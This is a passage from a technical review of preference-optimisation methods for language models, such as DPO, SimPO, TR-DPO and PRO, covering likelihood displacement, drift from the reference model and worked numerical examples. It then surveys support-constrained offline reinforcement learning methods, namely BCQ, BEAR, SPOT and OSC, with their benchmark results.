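
The subtracted term raises the margin that the policy has to reach, especially for pairs that are improbable under the reference model. For C and A the square bracket is about 51, so at β = 1 a γ of about 0.03 is enough to make the optimal ranking correct. But the formula cannot apply literally to long responses, because the reciprocal of a probability such as e^−200 is nearly 10^87. The γ of 0.25 in the experiments therefore makes sense only with some rescaling that the formula omits. A stricter version, which requires a minimum margin on every pair, has a more elaborate theory but no experimental results yet.

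In the main experiment, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO scored 28.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts with a language model as judge. The 90% confidence intervals do not overlap. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rates were much closer, at 26.6% for CPO and 25.1% for DPO.

A test with deliberately damaged reference models is more informative, because the origin of their bad preferences is known. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, which taught it to write worse answers. They then used it as both the reference model and the starting policy, and trained on the remaining pairs with their correct labels. DPO's length-controlled win rates were between 15% and 17%, and CPO's were between 24% and 28%. CPO recovered much better, and it was the method that pushed harder against the reference model's bad preferences.

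They also compared CPO with HyPO's rule, plain clipping of Δ_ref at zero, on an undamaged reference model. Clipping reached 23.9% and CPO 34.0%. This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' results, but the test included no DPO score from the same judge, so clipping may still have beaten DPO there.

### Moving, dropping or rescaling the anchor

Other methods loosen DPO's tie to the reference model without checking which pairs the reference model gets wrong. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) proposed trust region DPO (TR-DPO), which updates the reference model to follow the policy during training. It does this either by blending a fraction of the policy's parameters into the reference model at every step (a soft update) or by replacing the reference model with a copy of the policy at fixed intervals (a hard update).

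After a hard update the two margins are equal and the weight returns to 0.5. If a hard update came each time the policy had gained 10 nats on a 50-nat gap, the weight would never fall below 0.27 before the flip, and closing the gap would take about an eleventh of the gradient updates in the idealised calculation. Gorbatovski and colleagues reported a gain of 9.5 points over DPO on Arena-Hard with Llama 3. Yuan and colleagues later found a gain of 8 points in their own comparison using a Llama-3-8B base model.

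Repeatedly updating the reference model removes the limit on how far the policy can move from the original. If every round reached the exact KL optimum, two rounds at β would multiply the original probabilities by exp(r/β) twice, giving the optimum for β/2. Four rounds at β = 1 would therefore produce the β = 0.25 policy from the earlier table, which did worse than no training when the reward model had overrated C. Gorbatovski and colleagues accept that TR-DPO loosens the tie to the original model, but argue that moving away does no harm if quality improves. To support this, they trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogue and had GPT-4 rate responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. At the same divergence from the original model, TR-DPO's responses received higher ratings than DPO's. This is encouraging, but the ratings come from a small sample and a single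 automated judge.

SimPO drops the reference model altogether. Its loss is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is now a fixed target margin. A pair that the policy ranks wrongly by average log-probability per token always has a weight above one half. The paper that introduced the method, *SimPO* (2024), credits its performance to the target margin and to the match between the training reward and the likelihood that the model uses when it generates text. DPO often violates that match, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* also notes.

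In Yuan and colleagues' comparison using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 46.0% on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.9% for DPO. In Yang and colleagues' comparison using the same model, the rates were only 25.9% and 25.1%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of dropping the reference model. *RainbowPO* (2024) points out that SimPO also normalises for length and adds a target margin.

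SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, so how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the length of training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which policies without the KL anchor were prone to severe degeneration as they assigned extreme probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives SimPO's gradient and finds that it keeps widening the difference in average log-probability after the ranking is correct, at least until that difference reaches γ/β. The gradient's weight is still 0.5 at that point. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the difference is half a nat per token, or 100 nats between two responses of 200 tokens.

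Removing Δ_ref from the DPO loss also discards prior knowledge. Without SimPO's other changes, removing the term is equivalent to using a reference model that assigns every text the same probability. The optimal policy then depends only on reward, so garbled strings can take probability away from good answers because there are so many of them.

Yuan and colleagues compared these methods from four starting points. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

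| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| TR-DPO | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| SimPO | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| HyPO, full version | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

All three alternatives beat DPO in every setting. TR-DPO beats SimPO on both Llama models but does worse on both Mistral models, so the results don't show whether updating the reference model is better than discarding it. HyPO had an advantage in these runs because its reference model had already been trained with SimPO.

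The remaining approach keeps the reference model and varies β. For a 50-nat gap to have the same weight at the flip as a 10-nat gap has at β = 0.1, β would have to fall to 0.02. The method in *β-DPO* (2024) adjusts β for each batch of training pairs, by a rule that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes as

β_batch = [ 1 + a( M̄ − M_0 ) ] β_0.

M̄ is the average difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses in the batch, M_0 is a baseline value, and a sets how strongly β responds to the difference between M̄ and M_0. When M̄ exceeds M_0, β rises and keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

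Adjusting β for each batch raised DPO's score from 50.17 to 57.68 on one mixture of training data and from 29.15 to 34.92 on another. On the second mixture, setting β separately for each example cut the score to 16.82. *β-DPO* attributes this to outliers, which produced excessively high or low values of β.

The rule is poorly suited to pessimistic pairs. It adjusts β according to how far the policy has moved relative to the reference model, regardless of whether the reference model was right. If applied to a single pair with a 50-nat gap, it would raise β as the policy made progress, and the gradient would fade sooner. The penalty on divergence also stops being uniform across batches. A batch with a low β can move the policy much further than the developers' chosen β_0 would allow, and the trained policy no longer corresponds to the optimum of any single KL-penalised objective.

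### Does a wrong ranking mean worse text?

A large gap in log-probability need not reflect a mistaken preference. Long responses are generally less probable than short ones of the same quality. If each token lowers the log-probability by one nat on average, 50 extra tokens lower it by 50 nats. Chen and colleagues note that labellers often prefer the longer response, so many pessimistic pairs may consist of a thorough answer and a short one. When they divided log-probabilities by length, the accuracy of the four models they compared with perfect training rose from 40–42% to 53–54%. Length thus accounts for scores below one half, but the corrected scores are still close to chance. They caution that the corrected scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities.

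Style raises a similar problem. Suppose a policy gives a detailed answer 90% of the time, spread evenly over e^200 possible wordings, and a curt answer 10% of the time, spread evenly over e^20 wordings. Any particular detailed answer is then about 178 nats less probable than any curt one. On a dataset that compares one of each, this policy would look badly wrong, even though 90% of its answers are the kind people prefer.

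In such cases DPO is right to subtract Δ_ref. At β = 0.1, a three-to-one preference for the detailed answer means the margin should rise by 11 nats, whatever the reference margin was. The subtraction removes differences in likelihood that come from length and wording, and leaves the change implied by the labels. Methods that require a positive whole-response margin would keep raising it until the long text was as probable as the short one, which could encourage longer answers generally. The controlled HyPO run hints at this effect, since its raw win rate rose by 6.6 points over DPO and its length-controlled win rate by 4.5. SimPO avoids the simplest form of the problem by dividing each response's log-probability by its length.

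The benchmark results also show that a policy can improve substantially without correcting most rankings. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.5% to 25.1%, even though nearly half the pairs violated the paper's condition.

Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses from Pythia 2.8B. Early in DPO training, the two measures rose together. Once the policy had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy continued to rise while the win rate fell. They also trained models with Δ_ref multiplied by factors from 0 to 2, and found that the two measures moved together when the reference model had more influence. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired before preference training.

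Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor target. If training doesn't flip the model's ranking of a pair, that is weak evidence of over-conservatism unless something else shows that the reference model's preference is bad. Yang and colleagues' test with damaged reference models has that further evidence, because the experimenters trained the bad preference into the models. It is missing for the 45% of pessimistic pairs in ordinary datasets, because neither Yuan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues separated differences in quality from differences in length and wording when they counted those pairs.

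## Why the same training can drift away from the data

DPO often moves policies a long way from the reference model, even when it corrects few of that model's rankings, and quality falls when they go too far. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which offline training lost more quality than online training, and the coverage and quality of the data could not convincingly explain the difference.

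### Both responses can become less likely

During DPO training, the preferred responses often become less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that when Pythia-410M, a small open model, was trained on dialogue, the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell while the margin between them grew. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on likelihood displacement, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats it as a critical problem.

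The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. If the log-probabilities of both responses fall by 5 nats, the loss is unchanged. Each update pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected response's probability down, but the same parameters control both. When the responses are similar, these pushes largely cancel, and what remains can lower both probabilities. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) adds that the gradient fades once the margin is large, so nothing restores the lost probability.

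A fall in the probability of a whole response can look worse than it is, because much of it can come from a single word choice that the policy now avoids. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured the change in log-probability token by token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most tokens moved by less than 2.5 nats in either direction, but the token that fell furthest in each response typically lost about 10 nats. This concentration of the fall in a few tokens may be why DPO improves the text that models write even as the preferred responses become less likely.

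### Where the probability can go

Suppose we add a fourth response, D, to the running example. The reference model gives D a probability of 0.001, taken from C, which now has 0.019. A is a bare answer, B adds one paragraph of explanation, C adds two, and D adds five that mostly repeat one another. D's true reward is 0, but no labeller has seen D.

Let the policy have only one adjustable parameter, θ. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(θ × number of added paragraphs) and rescales the results to sum to one. The dataset has one pair, in which C beats A. With β = 1:

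| θ | Loss | A (rejected) | B (not compared) | C (preferred) | D (not compared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.700 | 0.280 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| 1.5 | 0.049 | 0.169 | 0.303 | 0.092 | 0.436 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

C has two more paragraphs than A, so raising θ always widens the margin and lowers the loss. But raising θ also shifts probability towards D, which has even more paragraphs than C. C's probability rises at first, peaks at just under 10%, and then falls below its level before training.

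Collecting more labels for the same pair would not solve this. If labellers chose C over A 88% of the time, as a reward gap of 2 implies, the average loss would be lowest at θ = 1/β. D would then have 8.5% of the probability at β = 1 and 85% at β = 0.5.

Responses outside the data can gain probability even without the extreme restriction of a one-parameter policy. When training can adjust every response separately, an update raises C's score and lowers A's by the same amount. C's probability always rises, but A is so common that it loses more probability than C gains, and the difference goes to B. In the original three-response example, widening the margin between C and A by 2 in this way raises B from 28% to 47%. B would have risen just as much if it had been the worst of the three.

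*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The training data consisted of five correct responses, marked as preferred, and five incorrect ones, marked as rejected, all chosen from 500 samples. It excluded the model's most probable response. DPO training raised the probability of both the preferred responses and the excluded one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes the same gap for good responses. If the comparisons omit them, the DPO loss contains no explicit signal to make them more likely.

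Unlike these four responses, a real response of 200 tokens may have a probability near e^−200, so when two such responses lose probability, they free almost none for other texts. The loss matters because shared parameters can extend it to the many similar texts that together make up much of the model's output. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the two responses in a pair declined steadily under DPO, and inferred that similar responses also lose probability while unfamiliar ones gain it. This inference is plausible, but the paper measured only the responses in the pairs.

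The text that trained models write gives more direct evidence. When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B with DPO on the Anthropic-HH dialogue dataset, its responses became much longer as training went on. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged them against the preferred responses in the data, and their win rate fell substantially. This is roughly what happens with D in the example, although length is only one indication of drift.

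### Why the KL penalty does not prevent it

DPO is equivalent to the KL-penalised objective only if the comparisons determine the relative rewards of all the responses. If labellers compare only C with A, the DPO loss determines only the odds of C against A. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.290, B 0.280, C 0.429 and D 0.001 therefore has exactly the same loss as the θ = 2 policy, which gives D 0.85. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 1.1 and 5.6 respectively, so the KL penalty would be much larger for the θ = 2 policy.

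Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, made this precise by deriving the DPO loss from a different objective. They kept the average reward but summed the penalty only over the responses in the dataset. The optimal policy then gives a response in the dataset the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( (r(y) − m)/β − 1 ),

where m is the highest reward of any response outside the dataset. (This assumes that the responses outside receive some probability.) The factor that depends on m is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from their odds, and the usual steps lead to the standard DPO loss.

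If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as y's, then y's probability falls to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference value. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives D a reward of 3. At β = 1, the probability of A falls from 0.70 to 0.013 and that of C from 0.019 to 0.003, with the rest going to D. The odds of C against A are still the same as under the ordinary KL-optimal policy.

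Asadi and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why displacement occurs. It shows that the DPO loss is compatible with an objective that favours displacement. But the same loss also follows from the full KL penalty, and DPO has no reward estimate for D that could move the policy towards it. Whether a policy drifts, and where, depends on how its parameters link the probabilities of different responses.

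*Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary limits on training also obscure DPO's equivalence with reinforcement learning. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes a similar argument and lists such limits, including model capacity, early stopping and weight decay (a mild pull of the parameters toward zero). Under such limits, minimising the DPO loss need not give the best policy those limits allow.

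In the one-parameter example with β = 0.5, the KL-penalised objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, computed with true rewards, is highest at a θ of about 0.7, where D has between 2% and 3% of the probability. DPO with unlimited labels for C and A goes to θ = 2. That policy scores −2.64 on the same objective, far below the untrained reference model's 0.32.

Nguyen and colleagues analyse the problem using gradients. At the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately the sum of a constant, a term that rewards a wider margin, and a term proportional to ρ², where ρ is the difference between the two log-ratios. When the current policy generates both responses, the gradient of the average of ρ²/2 is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the squared term acts as a KL penalty. This relation fails as the policy moves away from the reference model if the responses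 came from that model.

One part of the offline gradient pushes down the probability of both responses. Another part pushes responses back up when they have become less likely, but the two parts cancel exactly if every sampled response has lost the same fraction of its probability. The squared term therefore cannot correct a uniform loss of probability across the data.

To test how quickly the relation fails, they compared the direction of the squared term's gradient with that of the KL gradient in a problem with four actions. The two agreed closely when β was high. The agreement weakened quickly as β fell, and at the lowest values the gradients could point in opposing directions.

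In practice, β still affects DPO. Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B at several values of β and used 32 sampled responses per prompt to estimate its KL divergence. Higher values gave smaller divergences. They suggest this is because the DPO loss gives the model little incentive to shift probability toward responses very unlike those in the data. Another likely reason is that a higher β makes the gradient fade after a smaller change in margin, which slows the movement of every parameter. This restrains the policy as a whole, rather than specifically restraining it on responses that nobody has judged.

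### Weighting pairs by how likely they still are

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. They multiply the DPO loss on each pair by

w = [ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] · [ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ],

with a cap on w so that a few pairs cannot dominate. A pair that the policy has become more likely to write counts for more, and one that it has almost stopped writing counts for little. Before capping, and if the policy and the reference model can produce the same responses, the weighted loss equals on average the loss on pairs written by the current policy.

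IS-DPO was tested on summaries of Reddit posts with Llama-3.2-3B. A separate reward model, treated as the truth, labelled the pairs and judged the results. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. IS-DPO levelled off at a KL divergence of about 30 and did not decline. The only other method to avoid over-optimisation was χPO, which adds a penalty that grows faster than KL.

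The methods scored closer together on other tasks. IS-DPO's win rate on dialogue, with GPT-4 as judge, was 74.0%, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2 it scored 6.3%, between DPO's 5.8% and χPO's 6.9%.

The weight slows drift but does not change the point towards which a given pair moves the policy. In the example, the weight is 2.4 at θ = 1, 1.2 at θ = 1.5 and 0.08 at θ = 2, so updates shrink only after D has most of the probability. The weight is the same whichever of the two responses the labeller preferred. If each update treats the weight as a constant, the loss on repeated comparisons of C with A still has its minimum at θ = 1/β. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the average ratio of policy to reference probability fell during training and describe the effect as early stopping, which fits this account.

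### Holding the absolute probabilities in place

Other repairs add a term that does respond when both responses fall. Among the earlier ones, DPOP penalises any loss of probability by the preferred response. C2-DPO instead restricts the pair as a whole. Its logarithmic version adds

λ [ log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) + log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ]²

to the DPO loss. The quantity in square brackets is the logarithm of Nguyen and colleagues' weight w. The term is zero if the preferred response gains as many nats as the rejected one loses, and it grows quickly if both fall.

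However, equal changes in nats can be unequal changes in probability. At θ = 1.5 in the example, C's probability has risen by a factor of 4.8 and A's has fallen by a factor of 4.1, so the term is close to zero. But A's probability has fallen by 0.53 while C's has risen by only 0.07, and most of the difference has gone to D. A second version of C2-DPO instead constrains the sum of the two probabilities to stay constant. Its term would reflect this loss, since the sum falls from 0.719 to 0.261.

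Asadi and colleagues nevertheless got better results from the logarithmic version. They trained Zephyr-7B with each version and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers to 200 prompts with those of a DPO model. The logarithmic version also scored higher than DPO and three other repairs, including DPOP, on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 marks. The logarithmic version's weakness may have done less harm in these tests because long texts are all so improbable that the example's large transfers of probability cannot occur within a single pair.

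Im and colleagues also hold the pair's total constant, but use length-normalised probabilities. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. The added term mostly raised the probability of the few tokens that had fallen furthest and changed the others little.

Guo and colleagues traced the missing restraint to a term that is already inside the DPO loss. Let d be the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Then

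−log σ(d) = −d/2 + K(d) + log 2,

where K(d) is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(d). The first term rewards a wider margin and depends on the label. K(d) resists it and needs no label, so training could apply it to any two responses. DPO applies it only to the labelled pairs, where it is zero whenever both responses have changed by the same factor, even if both are a thousand times rarer.

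They proved that the lost probability is no longer arbitrary if K also covers pairs that include unlabelled responses. If an optimum exists, the probabilities of all unlabelled responses change by the same factor there. The factor is larger for responses that did better than average in the comparisons and smaller for those that did worse.

Averaging K over every possible text is impossible, so proximalized preference optimisation (PRO) treats all unlabelled responses as one "hyper response". DPO already computes the probabilities of the labelled responses, and the hyper response's probability is one minus their sum. For pairwise data, PRO in effect adds comparisons in which each labelled response ties with the hyper response. The hyper response has nearly all the probability under both the trained and reference models, so the ratio of its two probabilities stays close to 1, and the ties pull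 each labelled response toward its reference probability.

PRO's loss does not change when probability moves between responses inside the hyper response. In the example, B and D would form the hyper response, so a policy could move B's entire 28% to D without changing the loss. Guo and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that most unlabelled responses start out so improbable that moderate increases do little harm. This argument is less reassuring if many of those responses become more probable together.

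PRO still did better in the experiments. In the Pythia run, response length and win rate stayed near their early values under PRO but drifted under DPO. Guo and colleagues also trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, trying several values of β for each method and reporting the best. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the pairwise version of PRO scored 29.0 and DPO 19.2. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-controlled win rate was 20.2%, against 18.4% for DPO, but the raw win rates were almost equal.

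### Too tight on some pairs, too loose elsewhere

A single policy can show both the drift and the uncorrected rankings described in the previous section. At θ = 1.5, the example policy's loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.049, but the policy still misranks its only pair, as in the cases that Yang and colleagues describe. A is nearly twice as likely as C, and D is already the most likely response. The loss constrains the policy too tightly on the pair because it subtracts the reference margin, and too loosely on D because D appears in no pair.

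Tuning β cannot fix both problems. With unlimited labels for C and A, the policy settles at θ = 1/β, and C overtakes A only if β is below about 0.55. Any β that low gives D at least 72% of the probability. Raising β to 1 keeps D to 8.5%, but then A is five times as likely as C. The trade-off may be less severe in a real model, because many parameters can separate C from D. Still, lowering β to make a pessimistic pair's gradient last longer also lets the policy move further on everything else.

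Guo and colleagues found a case in which β failed even as a restraint. They trained a model with PRO on feedback that marks single responses as good or bad, after discarding 99% of the good ones. The model produced many repeated and meaningless tokens, and its win rate was 5.6%. Raising β tenfold and a hundredfold did not fix this. PRO has a second coefficient, α, which multiplies only the restraining term K. Raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2%, compared with 53.4% on the full dataset.

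A likely reason is that when a response becomes extremely improbable, the term that pushes its probability down and the term that resists both grow in proportion to β, so changing β does not affect which is larger. If the downward term is larger, the loss has no minimum at any β. Guo and colleagues proved that a minimum exists once α is large enough.

Separate controls do not remove every conflict. HyPO's clipping preserves the gradient on pessimistic pairs but does not control responses outside them. PRO limits the drift, but it pulls preferred responses toward their reference probabilities even when the reference model assigns them far too little probability. C2-DPO's logarithmic version allows larger departures from those probabilities. For example, a policy can close a 50-nat gap without penalty by raising the preferred response by 25 nats and lowering the rejected one by 25.

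Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation runs suggest that one method can sometimes reduce both problems. IS-DPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did at β = 0.01, where DPO over-optimised. At β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference model than DPO did and won more comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues measured win rates and divergence but did not check whether the extra movement corrected any of the reference model's wrong rankings.

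## Support constraints in offline reinforcement learning

Most of the methods described so far compare the policy's probabilities with those of the reference model. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have also tried support constraints, which limit which actions a policy may take but not how often it may take them. Under a support constraint, a policy can choose a rare action every time, provided that the behaviour policy chose it often enough.

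### The constraint and its threshold

Offline reinforcement learning deals with actions a in states s, which correspond to responses and prompts. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, set a threshold ε and let the learned policy take an action only if the behaviour policy π_β takes it with a higher probability than that:

π(a|s) > 0 only if π_β(a|s) > ε.

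When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, π_β is a probability density. *PIQL* (2025) sets the threshold at zero, which excludes only actions that the behaviour policy never takes. A positive threshold also excludes actions so rare that the data contain little evidence about them.

A distribution constraint, such as a KL limit, also restricts how the policy divides its probability among well-supported actions. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a behaviour policy that acts almost at random. A policy that has to match it will also act almost at random, even if the data are sufficient to learn a good policy. A support constraint would let the policy always take the best logged action.

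In the three-response example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, so a threshold of 0.01 permits all three. The best permitted policy always gives C and has an estimated reward of 2, compared with 0.66 for the KL-optimal policy at β = 1. The same threshold would exclude D, the repetitive response with a reference probability of 0.001 that came to dominate the DPO policy in the previous section.

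### BCQ: choosing among plausible actions

Support constraints grew out of a failure of offline learning. Many reinforcement-learning methods learn a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state and acting well afterwards. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two agents simultaneously on a simulated hopping robot, using the same algorithm and data. One agent generated the data as it learned, while the other learned only from the recorded data. The second agent did much worse in every trial. When the first agent overrated an unfamiliar action, it would try the action, and the result would correct the estimate. The second agent could not test its estimates this way, so its errors persisted and spread to the estimates for earlier states.

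Their remedy, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), takes logged states, actions and rewards as its input and considers only actions similar to the logged ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data, proposes n actions for the current state. A second network can adjust each proposal by at most Φ. BCQ then takes the adjusted action with the highest estimated value:

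π(s) = argmax Q(s, a_i + ξ(s, a_i)), with a_1, …, a_n drawn from the VAE and ξ between −Φ and Φ.

With n = 1 and Φ = 0, this is imitation of the data. As both increase, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

BCQ has no explicit ε, but n has a similar effect. Without the adjustments, BCQ applied to the three-response example is best-of-N sampling. The chance of drawing C at least once is 18% with 10 samples and 87% with 100. For a response with a probability of one in a million, the chance with 100 samples is only 0.01%.

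Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in problems with finitely many states and no randomness in the outcomes, a simplified version of the method does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data. On simulated robots, BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task, including one in which 30% of the logged actions were random. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) later reported results on D4RL, a public collection of logged data with scores scaled so that 100 is roughly expert performance. BCQ's total over nine locomotion tasks was 602, against 467 for plain imitation.

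BCQ often stays too close to the data. Kumar and colleagues found that it tended to perform about as well as imitation learning on mediocre data, and poorly on data from a random policy. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) likewise reported that existing offline methods trained on data from a single behaviour policy failed to outperform that policy.

### BEAR: comparing samples of actions

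Kumar and colleagues' alternative, BEAR (short for bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), needs no estimate of the behaviour policy's density. It trains several Q-functions on the logged data, uses the lowest of their estimates for each action, and solves

maximise E_π[ min_j Q_j(s, a) ] subject to MMD(logged actions, policy's actions) ≤ 0.05,

where both sides are averages over logged states. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares two sets of samples x and y:

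MMD² = mean k(x, x′) − 2 · mean k(x, y) + mean k(y, y′).

The function k measures how similar two actions are. MMD is small when actions from different sets resemble each other about as much as actions from the same set do.

With the kind of kernel k that BEAR uses, the exact MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so limiting it is not really a support constraint. BEAR therefore depends on a deliberately imprecise estimate of MMD, computed from only a few samples. In simulations, Kumar and colleagues found that this estimate was close to what it would have been if the logged actions had been spread evenly over their support. In their experiments, four samples worked slightly better than ten.

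When trained on a million steps from a half-trained policy, BEAR consistently beat BCQ and an unconstrained method. Kumar and colleagues also replaced BEAR's MMD limit with a KL limit. The KL version did well on near-optimal data but worse on mediocre data, even after they tuned it by hand. This is fairly direct evidence of over-conservatism, because only the constraint had changed.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that BEAR kept the policy only loosely within the support and performed poorly. They also quote a total score for BEAR of 142 out of a possible 600 on six AntMaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. BCQ's total was almost the same, though both figures come from an older version of the data. Kumar and colleagues themselves report that BEAR's performance sometimes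 declines during long training runs.

They also analysed what a constraint costs and saves. Let Π be the set of permitted policies. The shortfall from the best possible value is at most

γ/(1−γ)² · [ C(Π) · δ + ((1−γ)/γ) · α(Π) ].

The weight on a reward one step later is γ, which is between 0 and 1, and δ is the average error that updates leave in the value estimates. C(Π) grows when permitted policies can reach states that are rare in the data, and α(Π) grows when the constraint rules out the best policies. Lowering ε permits more policies, which tends to increase C(Π) and reduce α(Π).

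The error term in this bound covers only mistakes carried back from later steps. When a whole response gets a single score, γ = 0 and the term vanishes, but a policy can still lose reward by choosing an overrated response. The bound is therefore of little use for methods such as DPO.

### SPOT: penalising low density

Wu and colleagues returned to the density in the definition. Their method, SPOT (supported policy optimisation), fits a VAE to the logged actions and uses it to estimate log π_β(a|s). Ideally, the estimate would exceed log ε for the policy's action in every state. Since there can be infinitely many states, they required this only on average, and then turned the requirement into a weighted term in the objective:

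maximise E[ Q(s, π(s)) + λ log π_β(π(s)|s) ].

These approximations change the constraint considerably. Averaging over states allows very unlikely actions in some states if the actions in other states are likely enough. The added term also favours common actions over rare ones even when both are well above the threshold.

SPOT's penalty is the log-probability part of the KL penalty without the entropy part. It is a relaxation because a policy can concentrate on one well-supported action without being penalised for the loss of variety. When the example policy changes from the reference model to always giving B, the KL penalty rises from 0 to 1.27, while SPOT's penalty rises from 0.68 to 1.27, an increase less than half as large. With continuous actions, the KL penalty on a policy that always takes exactly the same action is infinite, whereas SPOT's is finite wherever the density is positive.

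In the example, the best policy under SPOT's objective always gives A if λ is above 1.09, B if λ is between 0.38 and 1.09, and C if λ is below 0.38. A large λ therefore makes the policy less varied than the reference model, while a large KL penalty would bring the policy back to the reference model.

SPOT does not rule out any response completely either. Suppose again that a fourth response has a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken reward of 8. With λ = 0.5, it scores 1.09 on SPOT's objective, compared with 0.36 for B and 0.04 for C, so the policy always gives this fourth response. A strict threshold of 0.01 would exclude it whatever its reward. Wang and Ge adapted the density-based approach to DPO.

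On the nine D4RL locomotion tasks, SPOT scored a total of 773, compared with 699 for conservative Q-learning (CQL) and 692 for implicit Q-learning (IQL). CQL lowers the estimated values of actions that the policy takes more often than they appear in the data, while IQL learns only from logged actions. SPOT's advantage was clearest on data from mediocre policies, where over-conservatism should hurt performance most. On AntMaze, SPOT scored 360, behind IQL's 392 but well ahead of CQL's 218.

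Wu and colleagues chose λ by testing a few values in the simulator, which may not be possible when training must be fully offline. Results got worse when they replaced the VAE with a simpler density model. In a version of SPOT that started with a randomised policy and no entropy term, the policy soon became almost deterministic and did poorly in the mazes. Wu and colleagues warn that deterministic policies tend to exploit actions whose values are overestimated. The standard version is also deterministic, but it reduces this problem by adding random noise to actions when updating the value estimates.

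### OSC: an equal bonus for every supported action

Gao and colleagues object to SPOT's remaining preference for common actions. They built a small grid task in which an agent can move only right or down, and only a zigzag path leads to the goal. The closer the agent gets to the goal, the less often the behaviour policy makes the correct move. A KL-penalised policy copied this decline. SPOT did well when correct moves were fairly common but failed when they became rare.

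Their method, OSC (only support constraint), gives every action above the threshold the same bonus:

maximise E_π[ Q(s, a) + λ · 1{ π_β(a|s) > ε } ].

The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. In practice, a steep but smooth curve replaces this jump because training needs a usable gradient. The density estimate comes from a diffusion model, which learns to recover logged actions from noise.

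OSC scored a total of 818 on the locomotion tasks, compared with 773 for SPOT. On AntMaze, OSC scored 374 and SPOT 360, a small difference relative to the variation between runs. The diffusion model accounts for part of the improvement, since it usually helped SPOT as well. But when both methods used the diffusion model, OSC's objective did better in every environment tested, which supports Gao and colleagues' criticism of SPOT.

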